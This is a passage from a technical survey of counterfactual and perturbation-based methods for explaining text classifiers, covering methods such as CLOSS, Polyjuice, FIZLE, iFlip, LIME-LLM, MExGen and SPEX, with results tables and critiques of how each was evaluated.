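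Some substitutions work only in combination, as with the "dull or slow" rule. CLOSS therefore tests random groups of substitutions and estimates the Shapley value of each substitution s as

average effect of the groups that contain s − average effect of the groups that don't

The groups are all the same size and cover only the positions with the largest gradients. A beam search then combines the highest-valued substitutions until the label flips, changing at most 15% of the text.

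Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on 1,000 IMDb reviews of up to 100 words and on QNLI, where the task is to predict whether a passage answers a question. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when the language model GPT-2 predicts a text better. The table gives the results for RoBERTa classifiers. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from BERT, and "unrestricted" means without the rules that protect the original meaning.

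| Method | IMDb: flip rate | IMDb: text changed | IMDb: perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | QNLI: text changed | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 95.8% | 3.1% | 72.4 | 94.9% | 3.3% | 92.4 |
| HotFlip, tuned | 92.9% | 5.1% | 122 | 96.6% | 4.0% | 125 |
| TextFooler, unrestricted | 87.3% | 5.7% | 93.9 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 101 |
| BERT-Attack, unrestricted | 93.7% | 4.4% | 78.2 | 93.3% | 4.0% | 87.1 |

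CLOSS and HotFlip flipped labels about equally often, but CLOSS needed fewer changes and its texts were much more fluent. Eight people who ranked edits of 100 reviews for grammar also preferred CLOSS, giving it an average rank of 1.54, compared with 1.68 for BERT-Attack and 2.50 for HotFlip. Without the Shapley values, CLOSS failed on 9.4% of the IMDb reviews instead of 4.2% and changed nearly twice as many words. Leaving out the embedding optimization raised the failure rate to 7.3% but lowered the perplexity to 63.3.

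CLOSS's edits look far smaller than MiCE's, but the two papers used reviews of different lengths, and CLOSS could change at most 15% of any text.

In an enthusiastic review of the detective series *Columbo*, CLOSS changed "one of the best Columbo episodes ever" to "one of the worse". The label became negative, although the review still called the plot ingenious and the actors excellent. Pope and Fern suspect that a few sentiment words determine many labels and that the classifier ignores most of the remaining text. In a QNLI example, the passage mentioned Luther's "last sermon", and changing "last sermon" to "new sermon" in the question was enough to change the label from answered to unanswered. The classifier seemed to rely on words that occurred in both texts.

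Other edits produced garbled text. CLOSS can replace words but not delete them, and in one review it changed "I loved this mini series" to "I lovedoo mini series". This edit shows what the classifier responds to, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know how the classifier treats normal reviews. CLOSS also needs the classifier's weights and runs the classifier about 560 times per IMDb review, compared with about 305 for the tuned HotFlip.

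### Polyjuice: edits for no classifier in particular

In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) separated writing variations of a text from explaining the classifier. They trained GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, each marked with one of eight control codes that describe the change, such as "negation", "insert" or "delete". A user gives Polyjuice a sentence and can also choose a code or the place to edit. From "It is great for kids", it can make "It is not great for kids", "It is great for no one" or "It is scary for kids".

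Polyjuice edits text without using a classifier, so it has no flip rate of its own. Many of its edits aren't meant to change the label. When people labeled edits for three tasks, 40% to 63% of the edits, depending on the task, had the same correct label as the original. The edits altered about a quarter of each sentence, compared with 70% for GPT-2 without Polyjuice's extra training. Crowd workers thought a native speaker had probably written 78% of the edited film-review sentences, 76% of the edited questions and 86% of the edited sentences for natural language inference.

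To explain a classifier with Polyjuice, a user has to run the classifier on Polyjuice's edits and select the informative ones. Wu and colleagues selected edits that contradicted SHAP scores. In one example, a classifier had judged two questions about helping a depressed friend to be duplicates, and SHAP gave the word "friend" little weight, but changing "friend" to "woman" in one question flipped the label.

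In a user study, 13 graduate students saw such SHAP scores and tried out their own edits before predicting the classifier's output for new ones. They mispredicted 45% of the surprising edits, hardly better than guessing. This shows that word scores leave a lot out, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether students predicted better after seeing Polyjuice's edits. Wu and colleagues had also picked the edits for which the scores were misleading, so a high error rate was to be expected.

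Collecting many edits can reveal patterns that a single edit can't. Wu and colleagues took 895 sentence pairs that a classifier had correctly labeled "neutral" and negated the second sentence of each. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the label to "contradiction" in about 43% of cases, but replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so in 92.8%. Some of the new labels were correct, but many were not.

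*TIGTEC* (2023), which presents a later method, objects that Polyjuice has to learn from existing pairs of originals and counterfactuals, which many classification tasks lack. McAleese and Keane compared five methods on a BERT classifier and found a consistent trade-off. Gradient-based substitution methods were good at changing the label, while Polyjuice and the newer method of prompting a large language model produced more natural text but often left the label unchanged.

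### GYC and CAT

Madaan and colleagues' GYC also uses GPT-2 but steers it with a classifier during generation, without retraining GPT-2. It first adjusts GPT-2's internal states until the model reproduces the original text. It then adjusts them further to raise the classifier's score for the target label, with a reward for varied results. GYC changed "I am very disappointed with the service" to "I am very pleased to get a good service".

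Madaan and colleagues used XLNet, a separate classifier trained on the same data, to check whether GYC's texts had changed label. By this measure, the label changed for 70.3% of texts on Yelp, 72.1% on DBpedia (short encyclopedia entries) and 42.8% on AG News. These figures don't measure validity for the classifier that steered the text. A high rate also means little if the new text is unrelated to the old one. A simpler way of steering GPT-2 scored slightly higher than GYC on DBpedia, at 75.3%, but it kept only the first two words of each text and generated the rest more or less freely.

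*Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAT, which adds a description of what changed. CAT finds important words with integrated gradients and uses BERT to replace them or insert new words beside them. It then chooses among the results using 42 further classifiers, each trained to recognize a topic such as medicine or politics. Its objective rewards edits that clearly change the score for at least one topic but affect few topics overall. It also rewards a new label, fluency and closeness to the original.

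A classifier had labelled the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" as science and technology. CAT changed "file" to "tax", which changed the label to business, and listed entertainment and politics as added topics and cryptography as a removed one. GYC's version ended with "sue juveniles psychiatrically". In two user studies with 75 participants in total, people found it easier to work out the classifier's label for the original text from CAT's explanations than from GYC's or MiCE's.

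### The editor's own idea of the label

All these programs except HotFlip and TextFooler rely on a language model that has learned how people write, which makes the edits readable. As a result, however, an edit may show what the language model has learned about negative reviews rather than what the classifier uses to recognize them.

Suppose an editor has to make the toy review positive and writes "brilliant acting, and the plot is gripping and fast". The toy classifier gives this a score of +2.5, so the edit is valid. A reader will probably conclude that "but", "dull" and "slow" all counted against the film. However, "but" has a weight of zero, and replacing "dull" with "gripping" would have changed the label on its own. The editor changed "but" to "and" because the new sentence reads better with "and". To check any change, we can undo it and run the classifier again. With "but" restored,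 the score is still +2.5.

This check catches unnecessary changes, but it misses features the classifier relies on if the editor never changes them. Martens and Provost's newsgroup classifier, for example, relied on address fragments such as "unm". An editor that produces fluent text would be unlikely to insert "unm" into a message, and would instead flip the label with sensible words about the subject. The explanation would be valid and easy to read, but it would not show that the classifier relied on address fragments.

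How serious the problem is depends on how much the classifier influences the edits. In Polyjuice it has no influence on the writing. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, points out that the classifier only filters the texts afterwards, and questions whether the result counts as an explanation of the classifier. The classifier has much more influence in CLOSS, where the candidates come from its own encoder, but this is also why some of them aren't words. CAT has a further problem because its topic scores come from classifiers trained on other data. "Cryptography removed" therefore describes a change in those models' scores for the headline, and the classifier being explained may not represent cryptography at all.

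MiCE lies in between. It uses the classifier's gradients to choose where to edit, and its editor can learn from the classifier's own labels instead of the correct ones. Ross and colleagues got almost the same results with both kinds of label. The comparison could not have shown much, because the film-review classifier was 95.9% accurate and the two sets of labels were therefore nearly identical.

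Ross and colleagues also planted a fault. In a tenth of the RACE training data, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" in front of the sentence containing the correct answer, so that a classifier would learn to rely on it. Test accuracy stayed at 84%, so the usual evaluation would have missed the fault. The phrase then appeared in 17.2% of MiCE's edits. A word-scoring method could not have found the phrase in texts that did not already contain it, so this is an advantage of rewriting. But someone who read only a few edits could easily have missed it. They also give no figure for a classifier without the fault, which would show how often the editor writes the phrase anyway.

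In 2023 Filandrianos and colleagues proposed a test that separates the editor's errors from the classifier's by feeding each counterfactual back to the editor. For example, an editor might make the toy review positive by changing "dull" to "gripping", then receive the new review and have to make it negative. Changing "gripping" back to "dull" would be enough, so if the editor changes three words, it has missed a smaller edit, and the classifier can't be the cause. The test needs no human edits for comparison and can continue for many rounds. It would not catch an editor that always changes "but" to "and" in one direction and back again in the other, since the edits would be equally large both ways.

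Specialist texts are also difficult because a general language model may not know how experts write. Dobiczek's 2024 master's thesis, *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, tested three types of generator on sentences from the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee. The judges, who included central bank employees, preferred small edits, and their comments suggested that misused technical terms made an edit less believable than plain wording did. Most common automatic measures did not correlate with human ratings of fluency or plausibility, although the size of the edit was strongly related to fluency.

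## Language models as generators of perturbed and counterfactual texts, 2023–2026

MiCE and Polyjuice needed language models with extra training, and CLOSS needed the classifier's weights. Once LLMs could follow written instructions, researchers could ask one for an altered text. The classifier they want to explain is a separate and usually much smaller model. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) found that LLMs wrote satisfactory counterfactuals in most cases across four language tasks. They did worse when the task was to identify how two named things are related, because they failed to follow restrictions on what those things could be.

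### One prompt or two

Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, proposed a method called FIZLE, which needs no training and no worked examples. It has two versions:

- **One step ("naive").** The prompt contains the text, the task and the label the classifier assigned. It asks the LLM to make minimal changes so that the label becomes a different, named one.
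- **Two steps ("guided").** The first prompt asks the LLM which words caused the classifier's label. The second asks it to change as few of those words as possible.

Neither version shows the LLM how the classifier responds to an edit, so its list of important words is a guess. Suppose the LLM has to make the review "brilliant acting" negative and writes "terrible acting". Any reader would agree that this is negative, but the toy classifier has no weight for "terrible". Only the bias of +0.1 remains, so the probability of a positive label is 0.525 and the label stays positive. "Dull acting" would have changed the label, but the LLM has no information favoring "dull" over "terrible".

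Bhattacharjee and colleagues explained the predictions of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDb film reviews, AG News (news articles on four topics) and SNLI (natural language inference). With the one-step prompt, GPT-4 flipped 99.6% of the labels on IMDb, 84.4% on AG News and 78.0% on SNLI, while GPT-3.5 flipped 59.2%, 49.0% and 56.4%. For GPT-4 and the later OpenAI models, the two-step prompt always flipped fewer labels but nearly always made smaller edits.

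A language model can reach a high flip rate by rewriting much of the text instead of making minimal edits. The one-step prompt with GPT-4o-mini flipped the label of every film review, but it needed single-character edits equal to 64% of the text's length on average.

### Better writing, fewer flipped labels

McAleese and Keane compared both FIZLE prompts with three older methods. They used 1,000 texts from SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and 1,000 from QNLI, a question-and-passage dataset. The classifiers were BERT models, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the FIZLE edits. HotFlip and CLOSS could change at most 30% of a text, and CLOSS ran without its embedding optimization. Similarity is 1 minus the share of characters edited, and lower perplexity means more natural text.

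| Method | Flip rate: SST-2 | Flip rate: QNLI | Similarity: SST-2 | Similarity: QNLI | Perplexity: SST-2 | Perplexity: QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 88% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 99% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 39% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |
| FIZLE, one step | 88% | 42% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE, two steps | 85% | 26% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |

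CLOSS flipped the most labels on both datasets, and the three methods that generate text freely produced more natural text than the two that substitute words. HotFlip flipped fewer labels on SST-2 than either FIZLE prompt, even though it has access to gradients. Polyjuice's low perplexity on SST-2 is less impressive because it changed almost half of each sentence.

FIZLE did much worse on QNLI. McAleese and Keane suggest that on some datasets nobody can reliably tell which words matter to the classifier without its gradients. Pope and Fern's results suggest a more specific cause, since their QNLI classifier seemed to rely on words that appeared in both the question and the passage. An LLM that edits for meaning would not specifically target those shared words. This would also explain why the two-step prompt did worse than the one-step prompt, since the two-step prompt restricts the LLM's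 edits to words it has wrongly identified as important.

### Checking the edit and trying again

McAleese and Keane recommended combining the two approaches, and later methods give the LLM some information about the classifier. After a broad 2024 study of LLMs as writers and judges of counterfactuals, Nguyen and colleagues proposed CGG in 2025. Its prompt includes the quarter of the words with the highest attribution scores, but the LLM still gets only one attempt.

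*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) lets the LLM try repeatedly to change the classifier's label. The program stops as soon as the classifier gives a version the intended label. Otherwise, the LLM receives its failed attempt with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words from a method such as SHAP or LIME, or the LLM's own critique of its edit. After trying "terrible acting", for example, the LLM would be told that the classifier still favored "positive" with a probability of 0.525, and could try another word.

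The table shows the flip rates for a BERT classifier on texts written by OLMo2-7B, a small open LLM. An SNLI text consists of two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and the LLM edited one of them.

| Method | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one attempt | 0.585 | 0.308 | 0.305 | 0.404 |
| Repeated attempts, no feedback | 0.964 | 0.742 | 0.508 | 0.778 |
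| Feedback: random words | 0.970 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.764 |
| Feedback: important words (SHAP) | 0.968 | 0.802 | 0.587 | 0.760 |
| Feedback: classifier's confidence | 0.964 | 0.784 | 0.660 | 0.826 |
| Feedback: LLM's critique | 0.984 | 0.735 | 0.638 | 0.770 |

Most of the improvement came from trying again, which had also been enough for MiCE's untrained editor on film reviews. Feedback helped further when the LLM edited the premise, but what the feedback said hardly seemed to matter. In three of the four columns, pointing the LLM to random words worked better than pointing it to the words SHAP had picked, though clearly better in only one. Wang and colleagues observed that LLMs often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing the words they had been given, which may be why good attributions helped so little.

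The program also has to stop once the label has flipped. When Wang and colleagues let it continue, the LLM sometimes undid a successful edit.

For sentiment, the gap in flip rates has nearly closed. Across three LLMs and every kind of feedback, iFlip flipped between 96% and 100% of IMDb labels, similar to CLOSS's rate on shorter IMDb reviews. Natural language inference is still difficult, and iFlip flipped only 44% to 83% of labels on SNLI. The comparison with CLOSS is only rough, because Wang and colleagues' main experiments compared iFlip with other LLM-based methods, not with CLOSS or HotFlip.

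The successful edits can also be large. On AG News, combining three kinds of feedback raised the flip rate to 97.5% with the two larger LLMs, but the similarity in meaning between the original and edited articles fell to about 0.46, where 1 means no difference. FIZLE's edits with the same LLMs had similarities of 0.86 and 0.71, though they flipped far fewer labels. Changing an article's label from sports to business may take so much rewriting that the counterfactual explains little about the original label.

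Using a stronger LLM may help as much as feedback does. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o flipped 90% of the AG News labels and 79% of the SNLI labels with a single prompt, although for a different classifier. More capable LLMs have appeared since both studies, so higher flip rates are probably possible.

In Wang and colleagues' user study, three people rated edits of ten news articles. Their average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 5.13 with iFlip, 2.93 with FIZLE and 2.67 with CGG. Three raters are too few for firm conclusions, and they never had to predict what the classifier would do.

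### Altered copies that read like sentences

LIME needs many altered copies of a text, whereas a counterfactual method needs only one good edit. Deleting words at random leaves unnatural fragments and yields too few distinct copies when the text is short. A five-word text has only 32 possible copies, including the full text and the empty one.

Researchers tried to generate better perturbed texts before they turned to LLMs. XSPELLS used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a list of numbers and reconstructs the text from that list. It compressed the text being explained, randomly chose similar lists and turned them back into sentences. Then it fitted a decision tree to the classifier's labels for those sentences. Its explanation consisted of generated examples for each label and the words that occurred most often in them.

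In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023), Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues objected that using an autoencoder to generate sentences explains one black box with another. A reader can't see why the autoencoder produced these sentences rather than others, and the quality of the explanation depends heavily on the choice of generator. They therefore proposed XPROB, which uses only word counts from a collection of real texts.

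XPROB begins with the most similar real texts that the classifier gives the opposite label. It then moves them step by step towards the text it has to explain, by working in that text's words one at a time. Each word w goes where it fits best, according to the score

P(w | word before) × P(w | word after) / e^(1 + r)

P(w | word before) is the share of texts containing the preceding word in which w comes directly after it, P(w | word after) is the share of texts containing the following word in which w comes directly before it, and r is the number of words that w overwrites. Each overwritten word divides the score by about 2.7, which favors small changes. To explain "the plot is dull", the program might start from "the plot is gripping" and replace "gripping" with "dull", because "is dull" is a common phrase and many reviews end in "dull". The classifier labels all the intermediate texts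 (up to 400), and a linear model fitted to its outputs gives the word scores.

XPROB looks at only one word on each side, which doesn't guarantee good grammar. For "the desserts were very bland", one of its texts was "desserts were the very bland". XSPELLS instead offered a counterfactual that had nothing to do with desserts, "great hotel at this".

Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, tested these methods on a BERT classifier for Amazon reviews. XSPELLS's decision tree agreed with the classifier on every text, but altering reviews according to XSPELLS's explanations lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.10 on average, compared with 0.35 for LIME and 0.58 for XPROB. A surrogate model can therefore match a classifier's predictions perfectly on generated texts and still yield poor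 word scores. LIME's result is not quite comparable with XPROB's, because LIME only scores words in the review, which the researchers could only mask, whereas XPROB also suggests new words to insert. XPROB took about a second per review, compared with 0.16 seconds for LIME and 12 for XSPELLS.

### One mask, one fluent text

LLiMe (Angiulli and colleagues, 2025) has an LLM write the altered copies. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues write in *LIME-LLM* (2026) that LLiMe lets the LLM paraphrase freely, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the output. For example, an LLM might paraphrase the toy review as "superb performances, but a tedious and sluggish story". None of these words are in the toy classifier's vocabulary, so it gives the paraphrase a 0.525 probability of being positive, up from 0.168 for the original. Because "brilliant", "dull" and "slow" all disappeared at once, a linear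 model can't separate their contributions using this copy.

Mihaila and colleagues designed LIME-LLM to keep the changes under control:

1. Choose a mask, which determines the words that must stay exactly as they are and the words the LLM has to replace.
2. Have the LLM write one fluent text for that mask. For half of the masks, it should choose replacements that preserve the classifier's label (a neutral infill). For the other half, it should choose replacements that push the text towards another label (a boundary infill), and it may not use synonyms of important words.
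3. Run the classifier on the 20 resulting texts.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, as LIME does. Copies that share more words with the original and are closer to it in meaning get more weight.

A single prompt produces all 20 texts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining one text took about 23 seconds, whereas LLiMe took about 24 LLM calls and over four minutes.

The copies now read like sentences, but a word's score depends on what the LLM wrote in its place. If a mask covers only "dull", a neutral infill such as "tedious" raises the toy classifier's probability from 0.168 to 0.475, while a boundary infill such as "gripping" raises it to 0.786. Each mask gets only one text, so the apparent importance of "dull" depends partly on which instruction the LLM received for that mask. With only twenty copies, the linear model for a 25-word sentence also has more weights to estimate than examples,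 so the penalty that keeps its weights small partly determines the scores.

### What the reported gains measure

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM outperforms LIME by 34% to 135%. They explained BERT classifiers on 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a word from the human rationale gets a higher score than a word outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5. The table also includes Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that removes words in groups. In the last two rows, LIME-LLM uses other LLMs to write the texts.

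| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME-LLM, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.682 | 0.659 | 0.544 |
| LIME-LLM, GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.550 | 0.578 |

LIME-LLM's 135% gain over LIME on CoLA is a rise from 0.255, far below chance, to 0.598, not much above it. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's low score to broken sentences, which they say provide "no signal" about grammar. But without a signal, LIME would have scored about 0.5. A score of 0.255 means it usually gave the words people had marked lower scores than the rest. Reversing its ranking would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's main results. Partition SHAP also removes words,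 but it scored slightly above chance.

One possible cause is a reversed sign. If the LIME scores measured evidence for "acceptable" instead of "unacceptable", the words that made a sentence ungrammatical would be ranked last. On SST-2, where half the texts are positive and half negative, the same mistake would affect only one half and leave an average near 0.5, which is what LIME got. This is a guess, but until someone rules it out, the percentage improvements over LIME mean very little.

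Partition SHAP is a better baseline, and LIME-LLM's gains over it are 29%, 20% and 10%. With only 50 texts per dataset, the 10% gain could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which gives more weight to whether the top-ranked words are in the rationale, both Partition SHAP and integrated gradients did better than LIME-LLM on SST-2. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because its LLM refused to paraphrase hateful posts, so its score there is based on about seven texts.

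Even a reliable gain would show only that LIME-LLM's explanations agree better with people's, which is a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness. When Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier relied on "Posting" to recognize atheism, a faithful explanation had to name that word and would have scored badly against a human rationale. Mihaila and colleagues also tested only texts the classifier had labeled correctly, which leaves out the cases where its reasons are most likely to differ from a person's.

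LIME-LLM has an advantage on this measure that is unrelated to the classifier. It tends to mask words that seem important beforehand, such as strong sentiment words, and the LLM that fills the gaps can already predict fairly well which words people find important. The researchers also refined their prompts using rationales, while LIME ran with its default settings. The origin of the rationales is not entirely clear, because the paper's main text describes independent human annotation for SST-2 and CoLA, but according to an appendix, the annotators verified LLM-generated rationales.

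The methods in the last three rows of the table all explain the same classifiers. On SST-2, replacing Claude with GPT-4.1 lowers the score from 0.681 to 0.578, a bigger difference than the one between LIME-LLM and integrated gradients. Some of what LIME-LLM attributes to the classifier must therefore come from the LLM that wrote the texts. Planted shortcuts, like those Bastings and colleagues inserted, would be a stricter test, because the LLM's training would not have linked a made-up token to any label.

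## Explaining a large language model used as a classifier, 2023–2026

In LIME-LLM, a large model wrote the altered texts and a small BERT classifier labeled them. LIME and SHAP still work in principle when the LLM itself is the classifier, but they require many calls to the model. Explaining 500 documents with 1,000 altered copies of each takes 500,000 calls, or nearly six days at one second per call if they run one after another. Running the calls in parallel takes less time but costs the same. LIME's default of 5,000 copies per document would raise the total to 2.5 million calls.

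### Labels without probabilities

Many commercial LLMs return only text, so an explainer may get the label "negative" without a probability. Suppose an LLM behaved exactly like the toy classifier on "brilliant acting, but the plot is dull and slow" but returned only the label. Deleting any single word leaves the label negative, so every word scores zero. Deleting several words at once shows that the label stays negative as long as "dull" or "slow" remains. But "brilliant" drops out of the explanation, because its weight of +1.0 changes the probabilities and never decides the label, whichever other words are deleted.

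If the LLM's answers vary between calls, one can estimate a probability by repeating the question many times. With 25 repeats, the 500,000 calls become 12.5 million, and the standard error can still be as large as 0.1. The decision models of 2026 return a probability for each permitted answer, so people who can use them do not need to repeat the question.

Besides the text to be classified, the prompt contains an instruction, the names of the labels and perhaps some worked examples, and any of these can affect the answer. If a program deletes the instruction, the LLM may chat instead of classifying. If the program leaves the instruction unchanged, the explanation holds only for that wording.

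Long documents also have too many words to perturb one at a time. A linear model for a 256-word text has 256 weights, so 1,000 altered copies give about four examples per weight.

### Sentences first, then words

Scoring larger pieces of text can reduce the number of model calls. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposed MExGen, which divides a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It scores the larger units first, then splits only the most important ones and scores their parts. The user can exclude parts of the prompt, such as a fixed template, from scoring.

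MExGen's version of LIME, called C-LIME, makes the number of altered copies proportional to the number of units. It also changes only a few units at a time, so the copies stay close to the original. With ten copies per unit, for example, a 256-word document split into 16 equal sentences needs 160 model calls to score its sentences. Splitting the two highest-scoring sentences into words leaves 14 sentences and 32 words, which need another 460 calls, for a total of 620. Scoring every word would take 2,560. For 500 such documents, the sentence scores alone would take 80,000 calls.

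Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed MExGen for summaries and answers to questions, where the output is free text, and a program can't fit a linear model to free text. They therefore convert each output into a number with what they call a scalarizer. If the LLM reveals its probabilities, the scalarizer is the average log probability of the words in the original output:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) × the sum, over the ℓ words of the output, of log P(word | earlier words, x)

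Here x is the altered input. Strictly, the sum is over tokens, the words and parts of words that an LLM processes. For a one-token label, the result is the log probability of the label. If the LLM returns only text, the scalarizer measures how similar the new output is to the original. One choice is BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, using embeddings that take context into account.

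This works for a summary, which can change a little or a lot. But with only two labels, any similarity measure has just two possible values, one for "same" and one for "different", so a scalarizer adds no information beyond the label itself.

In tests, MExGen had the smallest advantage when it had the least access to the model. The researchers perturbed the highest-ranked tokens, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change in output, where higher is better. On news summaries from DistilBart, a small model with visible probabilities, MExGen's C-LIME scored 14.7 and Partition SHAP scored 10.7. With Flan-UL2, which returned only text, the scores were 21.3 and 20.0 on the same dataset and 31.7 and 30.7 on another. In a survey, 88 machine learning practitioners rated explanations based on BERTScore as more faithful than those based on log probabilities,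 though such ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems.

### Paying for the calls in advance

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, moved most of the computation into a single training stage. Their system, ESCI, estimates which sentences of a prompt influenced a chosen sentence of the response. They collect 20,000 responses from the LLM and train a surrogate model to give each pair of prompt and response a number called its energy, which should be low for real pairs and high for mismatched ones, such as a prompt with part of another prompt's response. A second, smaller network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that keep the energy low. Because the energy comes from the surrogate, ESCI needs no probabilities from the LLM and can explain a new response without further LLM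 calls.

ESCI was compared with a version of LIME adapted to delete whole sentences and compare the outputs by BERTScore. This version used 1,000 calls per prompt, so its total reaches ESCI's 20,000 calls after 20 prompts. But the prompts had only about 15 sentences each. At C-LIME's ten copies per unit, LIME would need about 150 calls per prompt and would reach 20,000 after about 133 prompts.

The saving also makes the explanations somewhat less faithful. Rezaee and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write short biographies from lists of facts. They measured how well the LLM's new text preserved a sentence of the biography when it saw only the selected facts, minus how well it did so without them. When another model judged whether the new text still implied the sentence, this gap was 0.108 for ESCI and 0.131 for LIME. When they measured similarity between sentence embeddings, it was 0.023 and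 0.301. Matching names and numbers between the facts and the biography gave 0.060 and 0.240.

ESCI learns which responses tend to go with which prompts, and this can differ from what the LLM relied on in a particular case. It sometimes detects an instruction's influence. For a playful answer about why people say "half a dozen", it gave the request "Explain like I'm five" a score of 0.82, while two LLMs asked to rate the same sentences gave it 0 and 0.20. But the method would need changes to explain labels. With two equally common labels, half of the "mismatched" responses would match the real one, so the surrogate would learn to reject correct pairs.

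### Words that matter only in combination

Scores for whole sentences don't show how the words within them combine. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although the effect comes from the two together. A text of 256 words contains 8.8 billion sets of five words, so testing them all is impractical.

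SPEX represents the model's output for a partly masked text as a sum with one coefficient for every set of words:

f(S) = the sum, over all sets T, of F(T) × (−1)^(number of words that S and T have in common)

This is a form of the Fourier transform, where S is the set of words left in place. In the earlier example, an empty text scores 0, "not" −0.1, "good" +1.0 and "not good" −0.8. The coefficients are 0.025 for the empty set, 0.475 for "not", −0.075 for "good" and −0.425 for the pair. With both words present, the signs of the two single-word coefficients flip, which gives 0.025 − 0.475 + 0.075 − 0.425 = −0.8. The pair's coefficient is almost as large in magnitude as that of "not", and a model that scores only single words can reproduce at most 56% of the variation among the four outputs.

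SPEX assumes that a few coefficients are large and the rest are nearly zero. It designs groups of masks whose outputs reveal sums of coefficients. Many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the masks either flips the sign of that coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which words it involves, so the pattern of flips identifies the words. Kang and colleagues take the shifts from an error-correcting code so that a few misleading outputs do not spoil the result.

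With their settings, explaining a text of n words takes roughly 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂(n) calls. That is about 30,000 calls for a 256-word text and only about 35,000 for one twice as long. Explaining 500 texts of 256 words takes about 15 million calls.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of calls about tenfold. They noticed that when a set of words has a large coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. In their tests on sentiment and image captions, this held for more than 80% of subsets missing just one member. Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX fits the trees to the outputs for randomly masked texts, computes the coefficients from the trees, and keeps the largest, of which about 200 were enough.

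The savings are relative to SPEX. In their experiments, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) masked copies for a text of n words, which means 4,096 to 16,384 calls for 256 words. For the 500 documents, even the lower figure gives about two million calls, four times as many as LIME with 1,000 copies. The extra calls provide information about combinations of words, which LIME does not provide.

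Both methods measure faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces on random masks. By this measure, ProxySPEX did 15% to 25% better than a linear model with single-word scores. But if each word has an even chance of being masked, nearly every test copy of a long review lacks about half its words. A high R² is therefore stronger evidence that the surrogate matches the model on out-of-distribution texts than on normal ones.

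Both papers also provide less evidence about LLM classifiers than their titles suggest, because their sentiment classifier was DistilBERT and the LLMs answered questions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that SPEX should transfer easily to other models, but that its developers tested it on only a handful of datasets. It also questions their comparison with human annotations, because the annotators marked individual relevant passages, not combinations of passages.

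### Predicting LIME's answer

*PLEX* avoids perturbation at explanation time by using a small network to predict the score LIME or SHAP would have given a word. The network passes BERT's embeddings of the word and of the whole text through the same two layers, then scores the word by the cosine similarity of the results. Training reduces the difference between this score and the LIME or SHAP score, with more weight on words whose scores are far from zero.

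The developers tested PLEX on classifiers for emotions, fake news, COVID-19 misinformation and signs of depression. PLEX explained a short sentence in about half a second, while LIME or SHAP took 5.67 seconds with 256 altered copies. To prepare PLEX for each two-label task, however, the developers first ran LIME and SHAP on 800 sentences. At 1,000 copies per sentence, that would take 800,000 runs of the classifier, more than explaining the 500 documents directly.

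The paper's abstract gives the agreement with LIME and SHAP as over 92%, while its introduction gives it as "up to 92%". In the detailed results, agreement varied with the measure. On depression, PLEX and SHAP agreed on the sign of at least 75% of all words, and of 98% of the words with scores of 0.05 or more. On emotions, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about half, so a reader shown three highlighted words would often see a different explanation.

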